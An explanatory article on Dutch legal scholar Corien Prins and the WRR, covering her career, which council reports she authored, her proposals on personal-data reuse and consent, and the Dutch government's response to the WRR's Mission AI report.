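# Corien Prins on law, digitalisation and AI

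## Corien Prins, the WRR and who wrote which report

Corien Prins (born 1961) is a Dutch legal scholar who works on how law should deal with digital technology. She is a professor at Tilburg University and chairs the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR, its Dutch initials), which advises the Dutch government on long-term questions. Over three decades she has written about computer contracts, privacy, digital government and AI. She published some of this work under her own name, but some of the best known carries only the council's name, so readers who want to know her views first have to work out which texts are hers.

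### Career and succession

Prins studied law and Slavic languages at Leiden and has held a chair in law and informatisation at Tilburg since 1994, according to the biographical note in *Privacy voor de homo digitalis* (2016), a paper she wrote with the lawyer Lokke Moerel for the Dutch association of jurists. WRR's *Appointment of new chairman of Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy* (2016) also lists a Leiden doctorate in 1991 and the presidency, until 2008, of the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT). She was an ordinary member of the WRR from 2008 to 2013 and later dean of Tilburg's law school. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Corien Prins appointed Chairman of the Supervisory Board* (2018) gives 1 April 2017 as the date she left the deanship and became chair of the WRR. She had been on Erasmus's supervisory board since 2012.

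In 2023 the Dutch research council NWO awarded Prins the Stevin Prize, worth 1.5 million euros. *Professor Corien Prins awarded with Stevin Prize* (2023), in Tilburg's university newspaper Univers, describes the money as funding for further research. The announcement did not link it to a particular project; the winners were to explain their plans at the ceremony that October. The prize committee praised her for helping lawyers and policymakers connect science with policy. Since 1 March 2025 she has also been University Professor at Tilburg. Univers (2025) describes this as a role across all faculties, in which she is to promote interdisciplinary research and make the university more visible to the public.

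Prins leaves the WRR in January 2027 after ten years, according to the prime minister's department (Ministerie van Algemene Zaken, *Benoeming nieuwe voorzitter WRR*, 2026). On 30 October 2026 the cabinet agreed to appoint Dirk Schoenmaker, a professor of finance in Rotterdam, as chair from 1 February 2027. Schoenmaker works on sustainable finance, central banks and European integration, so the council will lose a chair who specialised in digitalisation. It is unclear whether it will also publish less on the subject, because the chair does not decide that alone.

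### How the WRR works

The council started provisionally in 1972. Parliament made it permanent four years later with the *Instellingswet W.R.R* (1976), published in the official gazette, Staatsblad. Under the act, the council must supply scientifically grounded information about developments that may affect society in the long run, point out contradictions and likely bottlenecks in good time, and offer policy alternatives.

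People usually call the WRR independent, which is mostly fair in practice, though the word does not occur in the 1976 text. The Crown appoints the chair and members on the prime minister's nomination, with the cabinet's agreement. The council submits its reports to the government through the prime minister and publishes them only after the cabinet has taken note of them. Its independence comes from less conspicuous provisions. The council settles its own working method, can ask for studies on its own initiative and can approach outside experts directly. Government departments must give it the information it needs. The prime minister must tell the council what the cabinet made of a report, and the cabinet must hear the council if it asks. *Wet van 11 december 1997 tot wijziging van de Instellingswet W.R.R* (Staatsblad, 1998) later also took the WRR out of the general law on advisory bodies.

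WRR's *Council members* describes a "working council" of five to eleven people who do research and write reports together with the staff, and who decide collectively. The fullest outside account of how this goes comes from Subramaniam, Denktaş and colleagues (2023), in *Ruimte voor bezinning*, an evaluation of the years 2017 to 2022, most of which fall under Prins. They interviewed 40 people, 16 of them from inside the WRR. (The WRR commissioned the evaluation and put the committee together, so its praise deserves some discount. Its description of the process probably doesn't.)

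A project group of three to seven people, drawn from both the council and the staff, does most of the research and writing and keeps up outside contacts. Drafts go to joint meetings of staff and council, where everyone can contribute, and they come back so often that some insiders found the process too slow. The council makes the final decision. Subramaniam and colleagues note that this is sometimes awkward because the people who did the daily work do not make that decision.

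A small group therefore writes each WRR report, and eight to ten part-time members from different disciplines agree to publish it as their own. A sentence may be there because the chair wanted it or because someone else insisted on it. The 1976 act has no procedure for dissenting opinions, so it is hard for outsiders to tell who gave way on what.

The chair has more influence than the council's other members. In 2018 the government proposed that a chair should always be able to serve for up to eleven years. The previous maximum was ten, and a chair appointed mid-term to fill a vacancy could be limited to little more than five. Prime Minister Mark Rutte defended the change in Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2018), the explanatory memorandum to the bill. He argued that the chair bears a special responsibility for the council's continuity and must be able to give direction, including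 on the mix of expertise and the treatment of socially relevant themes. This role gives the chair considerable influence over what the council studies and who studies it, but it does not amount to writing the reports.

The government answers a WRR report with a formal letter to parliament, called the cabinet response. Subramaniam and colleagues found that people often judge a report's influence by this response, although direct effects are usually small at that stage because coalition agreements have already fixed much of the policy. One of their interviewees said that the WRR advises the next cabinet. An unenthusiastic cabinet response is therefore weak evidence that a report failed, at least in the first few years.

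### Prins's part in the reports

Prins was the council member responsible for *iOverheid* (2011), the report on a government that runs on linked flows of information about citizens. There is decent evidence that she personally agrees with it. Five years later, when she was no longer on the council and had no need to defend its work, Moerel and Prins cited *iOverheid* as a source for their thinking about the state's responsibility for the information society as a system. They also cited a 2012 article by Broeders, Griffioen and Prins, so she has also written on the subject under her own name.

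Prins did not write the Big Data report of April 2016, on the analysis of large combined datasets. Ernst Hirsch Ballin, also a Tilburg professor, chaired the team. Prins had left the council in 2013 and came back a year after the report appeared. She is easily credited with it because she later chaired the council and also wrote about Big Data herself in 2016. Her own text, *Privacy voor de homo digitalis*, deals only with the private sector, and she and Moerel alone are responsible for it. Any agreement between the two texts is therefore between separate authors, and differences don't mean that Prins contradicted herself.

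Prins chaired both the council and the project for *Mission AI* (2021), on how society should absorb artificial intelligence. WRR's *Project team Artificial Intelligence* lists Mark Bovens as substitute chair, Erik Schrijvers and Haroon Sheikh as coordinators, and eleven further members, including people who have since left. Coordinators are central to WRR projects, and Subramaniam and colleagues include research, writing and steering the content among the coordinators' tasks. A fair amount of *Mission AI* therefore presumably comes from Schrijvers and Sheikh. It is clear enough that Prins is responsible for the report, but not that any particular idea in it is hers, unless she has repeated it elsewhere. She and Sheikh have also written together on digital autonomy, separately from the council's collective work.

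| Work | Prins's position at the time | Who led or wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| *iOverheid* (2011) | WRR member | Prins, as the responsible council member |
| Big Data report (April 2016) | Not on the council | Team under Ernst Hirsch Ballin |
| *Privacy voor de homo digitalis* (2016) | Dean of Tilburg's law school | Moerel and Prins, in their own names |
| *Mission AI* (2021) | WRR chair | Team under Prins, with Schrijvers and Sheikh as coordinators |

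### Early work and the question of owning data

Before joining the council, Prins specialised in computing law, and some of her work was close to business practice. *IT-contracten* (Prins and van der Klauw-Koops, 1995) is about automation contracts. In the same year she led the evaluation of the *Wet persoonsregistraties*, the Dutch data registration act, and so approached privacy law by asking whether a statute works. The doctorates listed on her Tilburg University profile cover a similar range. Clarisse Girot wrote on the protection of users in IT contracts (2001), Eric Schreuders on data mining and privacy (2001), and Bart Custers on group profiling in epidemiology (2004).

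A popular proposal at the time for dealing with companies that profit from people's data was to let people own the data about themselves. It came mostly from American lawyers and economists. Prins (2006) examined it at length in *Property and Privacy* and concluded that European law leaves more room for such a right than Europeans tend to assume, but that the right would do people little good.

Supporters of ownership argued that a firm that collects personal data keeps the profit while others bear the loss of privacy, much as a factory pollutes a river at other people's expense. They reasoned that giving people a property right in their data would make the firm pay for what it takes. Companies already seemed to be treating personal data as property. When the online toy shop Toysmart went bankrupt, its list of 250,000 customers was the only asset still worth anything, and the company advertised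 it for sale despite having promised not to pass the data on. A judge eventually had Toysmart destroy the list in return for $50,000 from a Disney subsidiary.

Prins thought the usual European reply, that privacy is a human right and human rights are not for sale, was too hasty. The European Court of Human Rights counts some intangible assets as "possessions" and accepts that people can waive a fundamental right if they do so explicitly. Celebrities routinely make money from their likeness. Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones, for example, went to court over unauthorised wedding photographs largely because they had sold the exclusive rights to another magazine.

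Her reading of the European data protection directive of 1995 was bolder. The directives on software and on distance selling have clauses that stop parties from contracting out of certain protections. The data protection directive had none, and Prins concluded that people were free to bargain over their data, within the ordinary rules that protect the weaker party to a contract. She relied on a 2004 thesis by Colette Cuijpers, which she had supervised. This conclusion is the most contestable step in the chapter. Lucas Bergkamp, whom she quotes in a footnote, held that nobody could waive rights under the directive and that any agreement to do so was void. The absence of a clause is weak evidence for such a broad freedom, particularly in a law whose stated aims include a minimum level of protection.

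The case against ownership is stronger and does not depend on that step. Online services offer their terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, so a person who owned her data would sign them away about as readily as she now consents to their use. Ownership gives no bargaining power against a state with a warrant. Lawmakers would have to list the uses that need no permission and the uses that no permission can justify, which would make the scheme much like the directive. Some data concern several people, as genetic data concern relatives, and the co-owners may disagree about selling. The analogy with copyright also fails, because copyright rewards people for producing works, whereas the aim with personal data is to limit their collection and use. Putting a price on data might even give companies more reason to collect them.

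Prins acknowledges that she took many of these points from American critics such as Mark Lemley and Julie Cohen. She thought the debate overlooked profiles. The value for a company usually lies in models that sort people into types based on what many of them do, rather than in a single fact about one person, and the company owns those models. Someone could own every fact about herself and still not know which type she had been put in, or why. Prins argued that the debate should follow "lines of control and visibility, rather than ownership". People need to know who is classifying them, from which data and for what purpose, and they should be able to contest the outcome.

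That diagnosis still holds up well today, even though she was writing about radio tags and website personalisation. Her remedy is less developed. Prins asked whether the models, profiles and algorithms belong in the public domain, but left the question open for debate. She did not settle how far a company would have to open up a model or to whom, or explain how such openness would fit with trade secret law and database rights, which, as she pointed out earlier in the same chapter, already protect what companies compile.

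Purtova (2011) continued work on the property question at Tilburg in *Property Rights in Personal Data*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Prins and Paul De Hert. Prins's doubts about having individuals bargain over their data extended beyond ownership to consent. By 2016, Moerel and Prins were arguing that a company should not be able to justify its use of personal data merely by asking for consent.

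## What the law should control when personal data are reused

European data protection law focuses largely on the moment of collection. An organisation must state a purpose before it collects personal data, and it may not later reuse them in ways incompatible with that purpose. This rule, known as purpose limitation, works well enough for a travel agent who needs a date of birth to book a flight, but less well when an organisation combines data from many sources and only finds out afterwards how it can use them.

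Prins helped to write two proposals for controlling the reuse of personal data. The first (2011) is about government and puts the main check at the point where government links its systems. The second (2016) is about companies and puts it at every stage from collection to destruction. The WRR published a third, about security agencies, while she was away from the council. In that proposal, the main check comes when analysts build a profile and officials act on it.

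### Government: the decision to link

In 2011 Dutch politicians still talked about eGovernment, by which they meant better public services through technology. Prins, Broeders and colleagues argued in *iGovernment*, the English edition of WRR's *iOverheid*, that a different kind of government had already developed. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and the police were sharing information and using it for service, care and control, often all at once. Politicians had approved each system and each link separately, usually for a reason that sounded sensible, but nobody had decided on the whole or was responsible for it.

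A drug addict stole Ron Kowsoleea's identity, and for thirteen years government systems listed Kowsoleea as a hard-drugs criminal. Tax investigators raided his home while his two children were there, and he had trouble travelling through Schiphol airport. The National Ombudsman investigated and admitted that the records could not be corrected once and for all. Most errors are more ordinary, such as wrong addresses. Amsterdam once found errors in 7.3 per cent of the addresses in its population register, and could not tell how many came from fraud. When an agency copies a wrong address and passes it on, the next recipient has little reason to doubt it.

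Prins and colleagues sorted the arguments about such systems into three groups. Driving principles, such as security and efficiency, are the reasons for building a system. Anchoring principles (called "underpinning principles" in the English edition) protect the individual, mainly through privacy and freedom of choice. Process-based principles, meaning transparency and accountability, let outsiders check how officials weighed security or efficiency against privacy.

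There is no formula for weighing efficiency against freedom of choice, because they have no common unit, and the team thought that cost-benefit analysis would favour efficiency. One person's privacy also tends to lose to everyone's safety when officials look at one system at a time. The team therefore wanted a minister who plans to link two databases to argue the case in public, explaining what the link will achieve, what people will lose by it and which further uses are already foreseeable. Politicians often officially rule out a later use that they expect to happen. Privacy does not always take priority under this approach, because too much of it can keep the authorities from noticing a child at risk.

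Prins and colleagues attached "warning flags" to three situations in which officials should be most careful. One is sharing information in a network, where it easily ends up with no one in particular responsible for it. Another is combining data from different settings into a new record or profile. The third is using the result to act in advance, for example by classing a child as at risk or a passenger as a possible terrorist. Data protection law often ranks categories of data by sensitivity, with DNA near the top and addresses near the bottom. The flags depend on what officials do with the data, so even an ordinary address can deserve one.

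The flags do not ban anything, and the team deliberately left politicians to set the limits. That is defensible for an advisory body, but it means that a minister who weighs everything openly, notes the flags and still links the databases has done most of what the WRR asked.

The proposals for new institutions were stronger. A permanent committee would report to parliament every year on the state of government information as a whole. An "iPlatform" would show people which data the government held about them, who had access and why. An "iAuthority" would take over cases like Kowsoleea's and have the power to make every organisation in the network correct its records. The team also wanted a separate organisation to make government a more professional buyer of computer systems.

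The cabinet declined to set up the committee, the platform or the authority. In *Kabinetsreactie op WRR-rapport iOverheid*, Donner (2011) replied as interior minister that new institutions might suggest the matter was settled, whereas existing departments had to change their behaviour. He also thought that the WRR had offered no new norms. The data protection act and the human rights treaties already required officials to show that a measure was proportionate, and that test covered security, efficiency and privacy. This is a fair description of the law, but the complaint in *iOverheid* was that officials applied the test to one system at a time. Testing each new system for proportionality does not solve that problem.

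Donner did accept the warning flags. Plans for large IT projects would have to state whether the project involved privacy-sensitive data or the linking or enrichment of data, and the answer would count towards the project's official risk rating. Three proposed measures, on biometrics in immigration, number-plate records and passenger data, would get a privacy impact assessment in autumn 2011. A study due by mid-2012 would examine extending the government portal MijnOverheid so that citizens could see their data, follow exchanges between agencies and ask for corrections. When the response came out in October 2011, the tax authority had already started a programme to apply the WRR's recommendations, but most of the other measures had only been promised or referred for study.

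The response is weakest on correcting errors. For citizens who could not get agencies to resolve a conflict between two registers, Donner pointed to the ombudsman, the courts and an existing helpdesk for identity fraud. He saw no need yet for a new procedure because neither the nature nor the scale of the problem was known. But the ombudsman had already failed to resolve the best-known case because the office lacked the very power that the iAuthority would have had. The scale is also likely to stay unknown as long as no one is responsible for following an error from one agency to the next.

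### Companies: one test from collection to destruction

For companies, Moerel and Prins went further and proposed dropping purpose limitation as a separate requirement. They argued mainly that it no longer limits much. A travel agent collects data as a by-product of booking a flight, so the purpose rules out questions about the traveller's religion, for example. An insurer that puts a box in a car collects driving data first and then looks for correlations it can use to develop new policies. Collecting and analysing the data has become the purpose, and that purpose does not limit what the insurer may gather. The company also chooses its own purpose and has a commercial reason to choose a broad one.

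Consent does not adequately protect people when their data are reused. Moerel and Prins cite a World Economic Forum estimate that reading the privacy policy of every website one visits would take about 250 hours a year. In a 2015 survey by the Dutch research organisation TNO, half the respondents did not read privacy terms. Adding detail to a notice tells people more about what they agree to, but fewer of them read it. Companies treat a click on "OK" as permission without asking themselves whether the processing is justified.

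Under the law of the time, as under the law today, a company needed one of several legal grounds as well as a purpose. The grounds that matter most in business are consent, the performance of a contract and legitimate interest. Moerel and Prins would keep only the last and apply it when a company collects, uses, reuses and destroys data. The test has three steps:

1. The company, or a third party, must have a legitimate interest.
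2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, so the company has to take a less intrusive route if there is one.
3. The interest must not be outweighed by the privacy of the person concerned. Relevant factors include the kind of data, the scale on which the company combines them, what the person could reasonably expect, the balance of power between the two and the safeguards.

The other rules become part of this weighing. Consent can still tip the balance at the end, but it cannot justify processing by itself. A contract also counts, and its weight depends on the relationship, because an employee or the customer of a dominant company has less room to refuse. Moerel and Prins suggest that the more specific the contract, the more it should restrict what the company does with the data. They think companies often misuse the contract ground to justify processing that would fail the interest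 test.

Moerel and Prins would keep data minimisation, the rule against collecting more data than necessary, but would judge necessity by the company's legitimate interest instead of its stated purpose. The company could collect only what that interest requires, which may be less than the stated purpose would allow, or nothing at all. They consider the separate legal regime for sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, too strict and needlessly complicated. Sensitivity is already a factor in the third step of the test.

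Moerel and Prins open with the example of a flu app. Moerel also uses it in *Purpose or Interest*, a short English account of the paper. The app follows a person's movements and phone calls, predicts whether she is about to get flu and tells her which friends to avoid. (Alex Pentland's group at MIT had identified people with flu from such data before they knew they were ill.) One version is a commercial service, and the other belongs to the World Health Organization, which uses it to protect people in a pandemic. Both collect data to predict illness, so their purpose is the same, but Moerel and Prins expect most people to welcome the WHO's version far more warmly, even if the WHO hired a company to run it.

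The two apps look much alike under purpose limitation. Each can name its purpose, use only the data the prediction needs and ask for consent. The interest test would separate them roughly as follows. The commercial provider has an interest in selling a service, and its users have an interest in staying well. The provider would have to explain why the prediction cannot run on the phone itself, without a central database, and justify labelling friends as infectious, including friends who may never have agreed to anything. The WHO would face the same questions, but it could justify more because its interest is much stronger. Having to justify the labels might still lead it to track the epidemic with grouped figures and keep personal warnings for cases where they help.

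The example shows clearly what the test does, but it is weaker as proof that purpose limitation fails. The purposes are identical only if described broadly. "Selling flu warnings" and "containing a pandemic" are different purposes, and the law already requires a specific one. The WHO is also an odd choice for a proposal that covers only the private sector.

Moerel and Prins wanted the law to regulate the collection of personal data as well as its use. The idea of regulating only use has support mainly in the United States, where its advocates compare it to advertising law, which lets anyone advertise but punishes those who mislead. Moerel and Prins saw a lot in its favour, but rejected it because governments and companies would soon gather data without restraint, for instance by placing sniffers on telecom networks, on the grounds that the data might be useful one day. Their own test requires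 a legitimate interest before collection starts, and it is hard to see how possible future usefulness could count as one.

### Objections to a single test

The most obvious worry is that companies would gain more freedom. Moerel and Prins cite a letter of 3 September 2015 from the chair of the Dutch privacy regulator as an example of the fear that an approach like theirs would lower protection. The minister of security and justice denied this a month later. Moerel and Prins reply that nothing in their proposal automatically permits more processing, and that some of what companies now do with consent would become unlawful. This is correct, but whether protection rises or falls would depend on how strictly the test is applied.

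The company would be the first to weigh the interests involved. Moerel and Prins object that a company picks its own purpose while having money at stake, but under their proposal the same company would weigh its own interest against its customers' privacy. They do put the burden of proof on the company and want to rely less on individuals to enforce the rules. Companies would have to build privacy protection into their systems from the start, and so, where appropriate, would suppliers of infrastructure, who gain nothing by getting round the rules. Moerel and Prins also cite the *Google Spain* judgment of 2014 as a sign that the EU's Court of Justice already expects companies to weigh interests broadly. Google can afford a department to do this, but a small firm would probably find a fixed rule easier to follow, and a regulator would find it easier to enforce.

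Although *iOverheid* was about government, it contains another argument against the test. Prins and her colleagues found that privacy and efficiency cannot be measured on a common scale, and that privacy tends to lose when officials weigh the two case by case. There is little reason to expect privacy to fare better inside a company. The remedy in 2011 was to make the weighing public, and the 2016 proposal would be much stronger if companies had to publish theirs.

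Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is also a constitutional obstacle. It requires that personal data be processed "for specified purposes", on the basis of consent or another legitimate basis laid down by law, and ordinary legislation cannot remove that requirement. Moerel and Prins could answer that a company that has to spell out its interest will in practice specify a purpose too, and the Charter does not mention the separate ban on incompatible reuse. So lawmakers could probably loosen the rules on reuse, but could hardly abolish the duty to state a purpose. Ending consent as an independent ground would also be awkward, since the Charter names it.

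The paper's strongest part is its diagnosis of the problems with consent, which lawmakers can accept without giving up purpose limitation. They could keep the existing rule and also require companies to pass the interest test. Companies can already do this voluntarily. In *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis*, the English version of the paper, Moerel and Prins (2016) explain that they drafted the test so that companies using it could comply with the then upcoming EU regulation.

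### Security agencies: rules for analysis and use

The WRR's Big Data report (2016) came closer to the approach that Moerel and Prins had rejected. The government had requested the report, which covered the police and judicial authorities, the intelligence services and the fight against fraud. Broeders, Schrijvers and Hirsch Ballin (2017) summarised it in English in *Big Data and Security Policies* and called for a shift from regulating data collection to regulating analysis and use.

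Their example of iCOV, a Dutch partnership against fraud, shows why. Its members, among them the police, prosecutors and the tax authority, put their data in a shared warehouse. A member that suspects someone can ask for a report on that person's assets and financial network, and the member's own legal powers determine which data the report includes. This is much faster than an ordinary financial investigation. By 2016 iCOV could also build profiles of fraudsters and search the whole warehouse for people whom nobody yet suspected. This would require no new data, so a rule about collection does little to control the change, even though it is a large one for anyone whose records are in the warehouse. People at iCOV were unsure what the law allowed.

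Broeders and colleagues also had a more principled reason. They argued that a free society depends on distance between citizens and the state, so the government should judge what people do, not their character or intentions. Profiling reduces that distance. It also produces probabilities, so the person an agency picks out may be an exception. The law also cannot rely on the distinction between personal and other data, because analysts can now often work out who someone is from data that do not refer to her directly.

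For the analysis stage they proposed a duty of care, with an internal audit and an external review, and a sunset clause that ends a Big Data project unless someone renews it. For the use stage they wanted tighter rules on profiles and on wholly or partly automated decisions. They also wanted legislation to make the organisation that processes the data responsible for the accuracy of its analysis and the resulting decisions, and supervisors to get more technical expertise, better access and more money. Wider access to the courts should produce case law that shows agencies where the limits are.

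The report adds these rules to existing ones, so it does not amount to the American model. But it does shift the emphasis away from collection, and the warning about sniffers on telecom networks applies at least as much to an intelligence service as to a company. Some of the safeguards look fragile. A sunset clause works only if somebody evaluates the project honestly before renewing it, and *iOverheid* had found that credible evaluations of government IT were rare. Wider access to the courts does not help a person who never learns that a profile singled her out, and secrecy is normal in this field. External review is more promising because it does not depend on the person finding out.

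The cabinet asked for advice on Big Data, security and privacy in May 2014, according to its response of 11 November 2016, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2016). The response led to a list of action points. In May 2018 the government was still reporting to parliament on their progress before a committee debate on Big Data, according to a letter on the website of the Eerste Kamer (2018), the Dutch senate. The government did follow up on the advice, then, though a progress report is no evidence that agencies changed how they build profiles. The advice did not cover business. A Tweede Kamer document records that a separate expert group looked at companies, with instructions to reconcile the benefits of Big Data with public trust in the internet.

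### Where EU law stands

Moerel and Prins finished their paper on 31 December 2015, weeks after the EU institutions had agreed on the text of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation, which has applied since May 2018, departs from their main proposal by keeping purpose limitation and by keeping consent and contract as independent grounds for processing data. It also does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interest in carrying out their tasks, so the single test could not simply carry over from companies to government.

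The rules on reuse require a weighing close to the one Moerel and Prins had in mind, but it starts from the original purpose rather than the interest. A company that wants to use data for a new purpose without fresh consent must consider how the new purpose relates to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect people and which safeguards it has.

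AI has since made legitimate interest more important. Developers train models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it from the web, and can hardly ask everyone who appears in it for consent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can be a valid ground for this training if the developer passes the three-step test. In November 2025, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed a GDPR article stating that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. The developer would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights and limit the data it uses. The proposal would also make an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep them out.

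The Commission's proposal relies heavily on the ground that Moerel and Prins preferred, but it is a much smaller change than theirs because it keeps purpose limitation and the other grounds. Moerel and Prins wanted the interest test to stop some processing that consent now allows, while the Commission mainly wants to give AI developers more certainty that they may process data. People would get an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for AI. To exercise that right, they would first have to know that a developer has their data, and Moerel and Prins had warned against leaving enforcement to individuals for much the same reason.

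## How government should deal with AI

Data protection law covers only part of what AI does, because some AI systems use no personal data. In 2018 thirteen ministers and state secretaries asked the WRR more broadly how AI might affect public values and what the Netherlands would need to absorb it well, according to oncologie.nu's *WRR geeft overheid en samenleving huiswerk over AI* (2022), an interview with Prins. The WRR answered in November 2021 with *Opgave AI*, published in English in January 2023 as *Mission AI*. The WRR advised the government to think of AI as something like electricity, which ends up almost everywhere and has effects that nobody can list beforehand.

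### Why the WRR compares AI with electricity

The comparison with the steam engine, electricity and the combustion engine rests first on how widely people can use AI. Economists call these earlier technologies "general purpose technologies". In *Mission AI*, Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers prefer "system technology", because AI consists of many connected technologies and affects society as a whole. An infographic on the report, *Opgave ai*, lists three marks of such a technology: it is everywhere, it keeps improving, and it leads to complementary innovation, meaning the other changes that make it useful. Factories, for instance, gained fairly little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the machines.

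AI had been a research field since a summer programme at Dartmouth College in 1956, but for decades its practical effect was small. Sheikh and colleagues thought that in the previous ten years it had left the lab and entered society. The Netherlands had already seen some of the harm it could do. A court had banned SyRI, a system for tracing fraud. The tax administration had used algorithms to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused thousands of parents, a scandal that brought down the third Rutte government.

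The usual response to such harm was to draw up a list of values, such as transparency, privacy and non-discrimination, and check AI against it. Sheikh and colleagues cite a count of more than 300 sets of ethical guidelines. They considered this work useful but were wary of relying on it. Any list drawn up at an early stage is provisional. AI also affects values specific to each setting where people use it, so a list that suits a bank will leave out things that matter in a school.

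Their historical examples show how badly people have predicted such effects. Many expected the car to make cities cleaner by getting rid of horse manure. Cars and trains also changed where people could live, and electrical appliances changed the position of women. A system technology can even change the values by which people judge it. The car, for example, gave young people a new kind of freedom and privacy, which changed what they expected of both.

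Sheikh and colleagues insist that the outcome of AI is unpredictable, but they still look to history for patterns in how societies adopted earlier technologies. They don't claim that AI will have the same effects. That is reasonable, though their examples are all technologies that succeeded. Supersonic passenger flight also looked like the future once, and a government that had reorganised itself around it would have wasted its effort. It was uncertain in 2021 whether AI belonged with the successful technologies, though it has since proved successful.

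### Five tasks and a coordination centre

The WRR derived five tasks from this history and made two recommendations for each. The first task is demystification, or finding out what people are actually talking about. Few people understand a new technology, so exaggerated fears and hopes spread easily. The WRR wanted the government to promote "AI wisdom" among the public, starting with registers in which public bodies disclose the algorithms they use.

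Contextualisation means making AI work in a particular setting. A hospital, in Prins's example, needs uniform, accessible, good-quality data and doctors who can explain to a patient that AI helped to choose the treatment. The WRR recommended training and certification for people who work with AI. It also asked the government to choose a Dutch "AI identity" by deciding in which fields the country wanted to develop and use AI.

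Large companies and governments are usually the first to use a new technology, and the task of engagement is meant to give other people a say in it. Digital rights groups such as Bits of Freedom already followed AI closely, but organisations for workers, patients, teachers or people in poverty paid it much less attention, and the WRR wanted the government to help them build expertise. It also wanted developers to hear from the people their systems are used on, who are well placed to notice mistakes.

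One argument for more active regulation is that rules are easiest to write while a technology is new. At that point few people feel any urgency, so companies are largely left to regulate themselves. The WRR asked for a broad legislative agenda that would also cover indirect effects, such as lost jobs and higher energy use. The last task, positioning, concerns relations with other countries. Governments tend to see AI as a race between countries, although system technologies have always developed across borders. The WRR therefore recommended "AI diplomacy", mainly through the EU. Prins added that China and a few companies were dominating the work on technical standards, and that the Netherlands should make sure it took part.

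All this would need someone to keep an eye on it. The WRR's closing recommendation was an AI coordination centre, backed by a ministerial subcouncil, which the trade magazine Computable described as a standing meeting of ministers. A slide presentation of the report, *Opgave AI*, gives the centre four functions:

1. It would gather expertise and monitor developments.
2. It would help ministries make policy.
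3. It would bring new developments to the attention of politicians.
4. It would be the official contact point under the EU's AI Act, which was then still a draft.

The centre could also publish a yearly "State of AI in the Netherlands". The idea resembles the permanent committee that Prins and her colleagues proposed in *iOverheid* ten years earlier. In both cases, ministries were handling parts of a development that nobody was watching as a whole.

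### Prins on the AI Act, hospitals and courts

Prins was blunter in the 2022 interview than the report is in its list of tasks. She found the Dutch government mostly passive on regulation and thought that too many people expected the AI Act to settle everything. She said the Act did nothing to protect consumers or patients against the risks of AI applications. That claim was too strong even for the draft, which set safety requirements for high-risk systems, including many medical devices. She had a better case if she meant that the draft gave patients hardly any rights they could invoke themselves. The final Act of 2024 lets people complain to a regulator and, for some high-risk decisions, demand an explanation.

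Prins's method for health care is more useful than her verdict on the Act. A government should first decide what it wants from care, which for her means quality and access. It can then ask which kinds of AI would help, what standards they must meet, who owns what and who gets to decide. Starting with goals makes it harder for a supplier to define the problem around its own product. But the method offers a minister no guidance when quality and access conflict, for instance when an AI system makes care available to more people but is somewhat worse than a good doctor.

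According to the biographical note in *Mission AI*, Prins studies what AI means for due process and for the impartiality and independence of judges. A general list of AI principles would be unlikely to include judicial independence, so the courts are a good example of why the WRR distrusted such lists.

These values suggest that judges can leave some supporting work to AI but should keep the judgment itself, and the AI Act draws a similar line. It treats systems that help judges research or interpret facts and law as high-risk, but exempts purely administrative work such as anonymising judgments. Its preamble adds that the final decision must remain a human activity. Cases in between are difficult, such as when a busy judge signs a machine's draft after a quick glance. A human has then formally decided, but the parties may reasonably doubt that anyone independently considered their arguments.

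### What the cabinet and parliament did with the report

The cabinet replied after eleven months, in October 2022. Its *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI'* endorsed nearly all of the analysis, then mostly listed things the cabinet was already doing. The clearest commitment was to set up algorithm registers and eventually make them compulsory for public bodies. The cabinet disagreed with the recommendation on the AI identity. It shared the WRR's premise that AI has broad effects, but concluded that it should support knowledge many sectors could use rather than pick fields. However, a small country cannot necessarily lead in every field that AI affects, so this breadth could just as well be a reason to choose.

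The cabinet also saw no need for a coordination centre. It had just set up a committee on digitalisation, with directors-general from almost every ministry. To support that committee, the ministries would meet regularly on AI, collect information from regulators and public agencies, and follow research. These arrangements cover a fair part of the centre's intended work, but they don't provide an organisation that people outside government could approach or that would publish its findings.

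Members of parliament debated the reply on 25 January 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). Van Weerdenburg, of the radical-right PVV, called it one big evasive manoeuvre and eighteen pages of window dressing, signed by six ministers and state secretaries. Van Weerdenburg complained that it answered almost every recommendation with an action plan or a reference to Brussels. The chair objected that the government had just launched an algorithm register and a supervisor for algorithms at the data protection authority. Van Weerdenburg conceded the point but thought it was the only one. Rajkowski, of the governing VVD, agreed with the cabinet's general line but wanted it to move faster.

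Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs, pointed to 230 million euros of investment in AI knowledge, innovation and talent. She admitted that the government's plans and the WRR's report had developed side by side, perhaps with too little connection. She thought a separate centre was unnecessary because the officials' committee, the new supervisor and the Dutch AI Coalition, a network of about 500 organisations, already provided coordination. Van Weerdenburg replied that this was a patchwork. The complaint has some merit, since each of the three bodies coordinates a different group and none has a full overview.

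In March 2023, Van Weerdenburg and Van Haga asked the government to set up the centre after all (*Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga*, 2023). The House rejected the motion on 4 April (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie*, 2023). Support ranged from the Socialist Party and GroenLinks on the left to the PVV and the orthodox Protestant SGP on the right. All four governing parties voted against, including D66, which had raised the idea in January in the hope of changing the cabinet's mind. The vote therefore looks more like coalition discipline than a considered judgment on the centre.

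The Netherlands almost certainly still has no such centre in late 2026. Several politicians and experts have since proposed other bodies with different jobs. In September 2025, *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* (2025) called for a council of independent experts to advise on AI, and the House agreed. State secretary Van Marum gave the task to an existing council on the national digitalisation strategy, according to the interior ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). He wanted to avoid overlapping structures and listed six bodies that already gave advice. The list began with the WRR and did not include a coordination centre.

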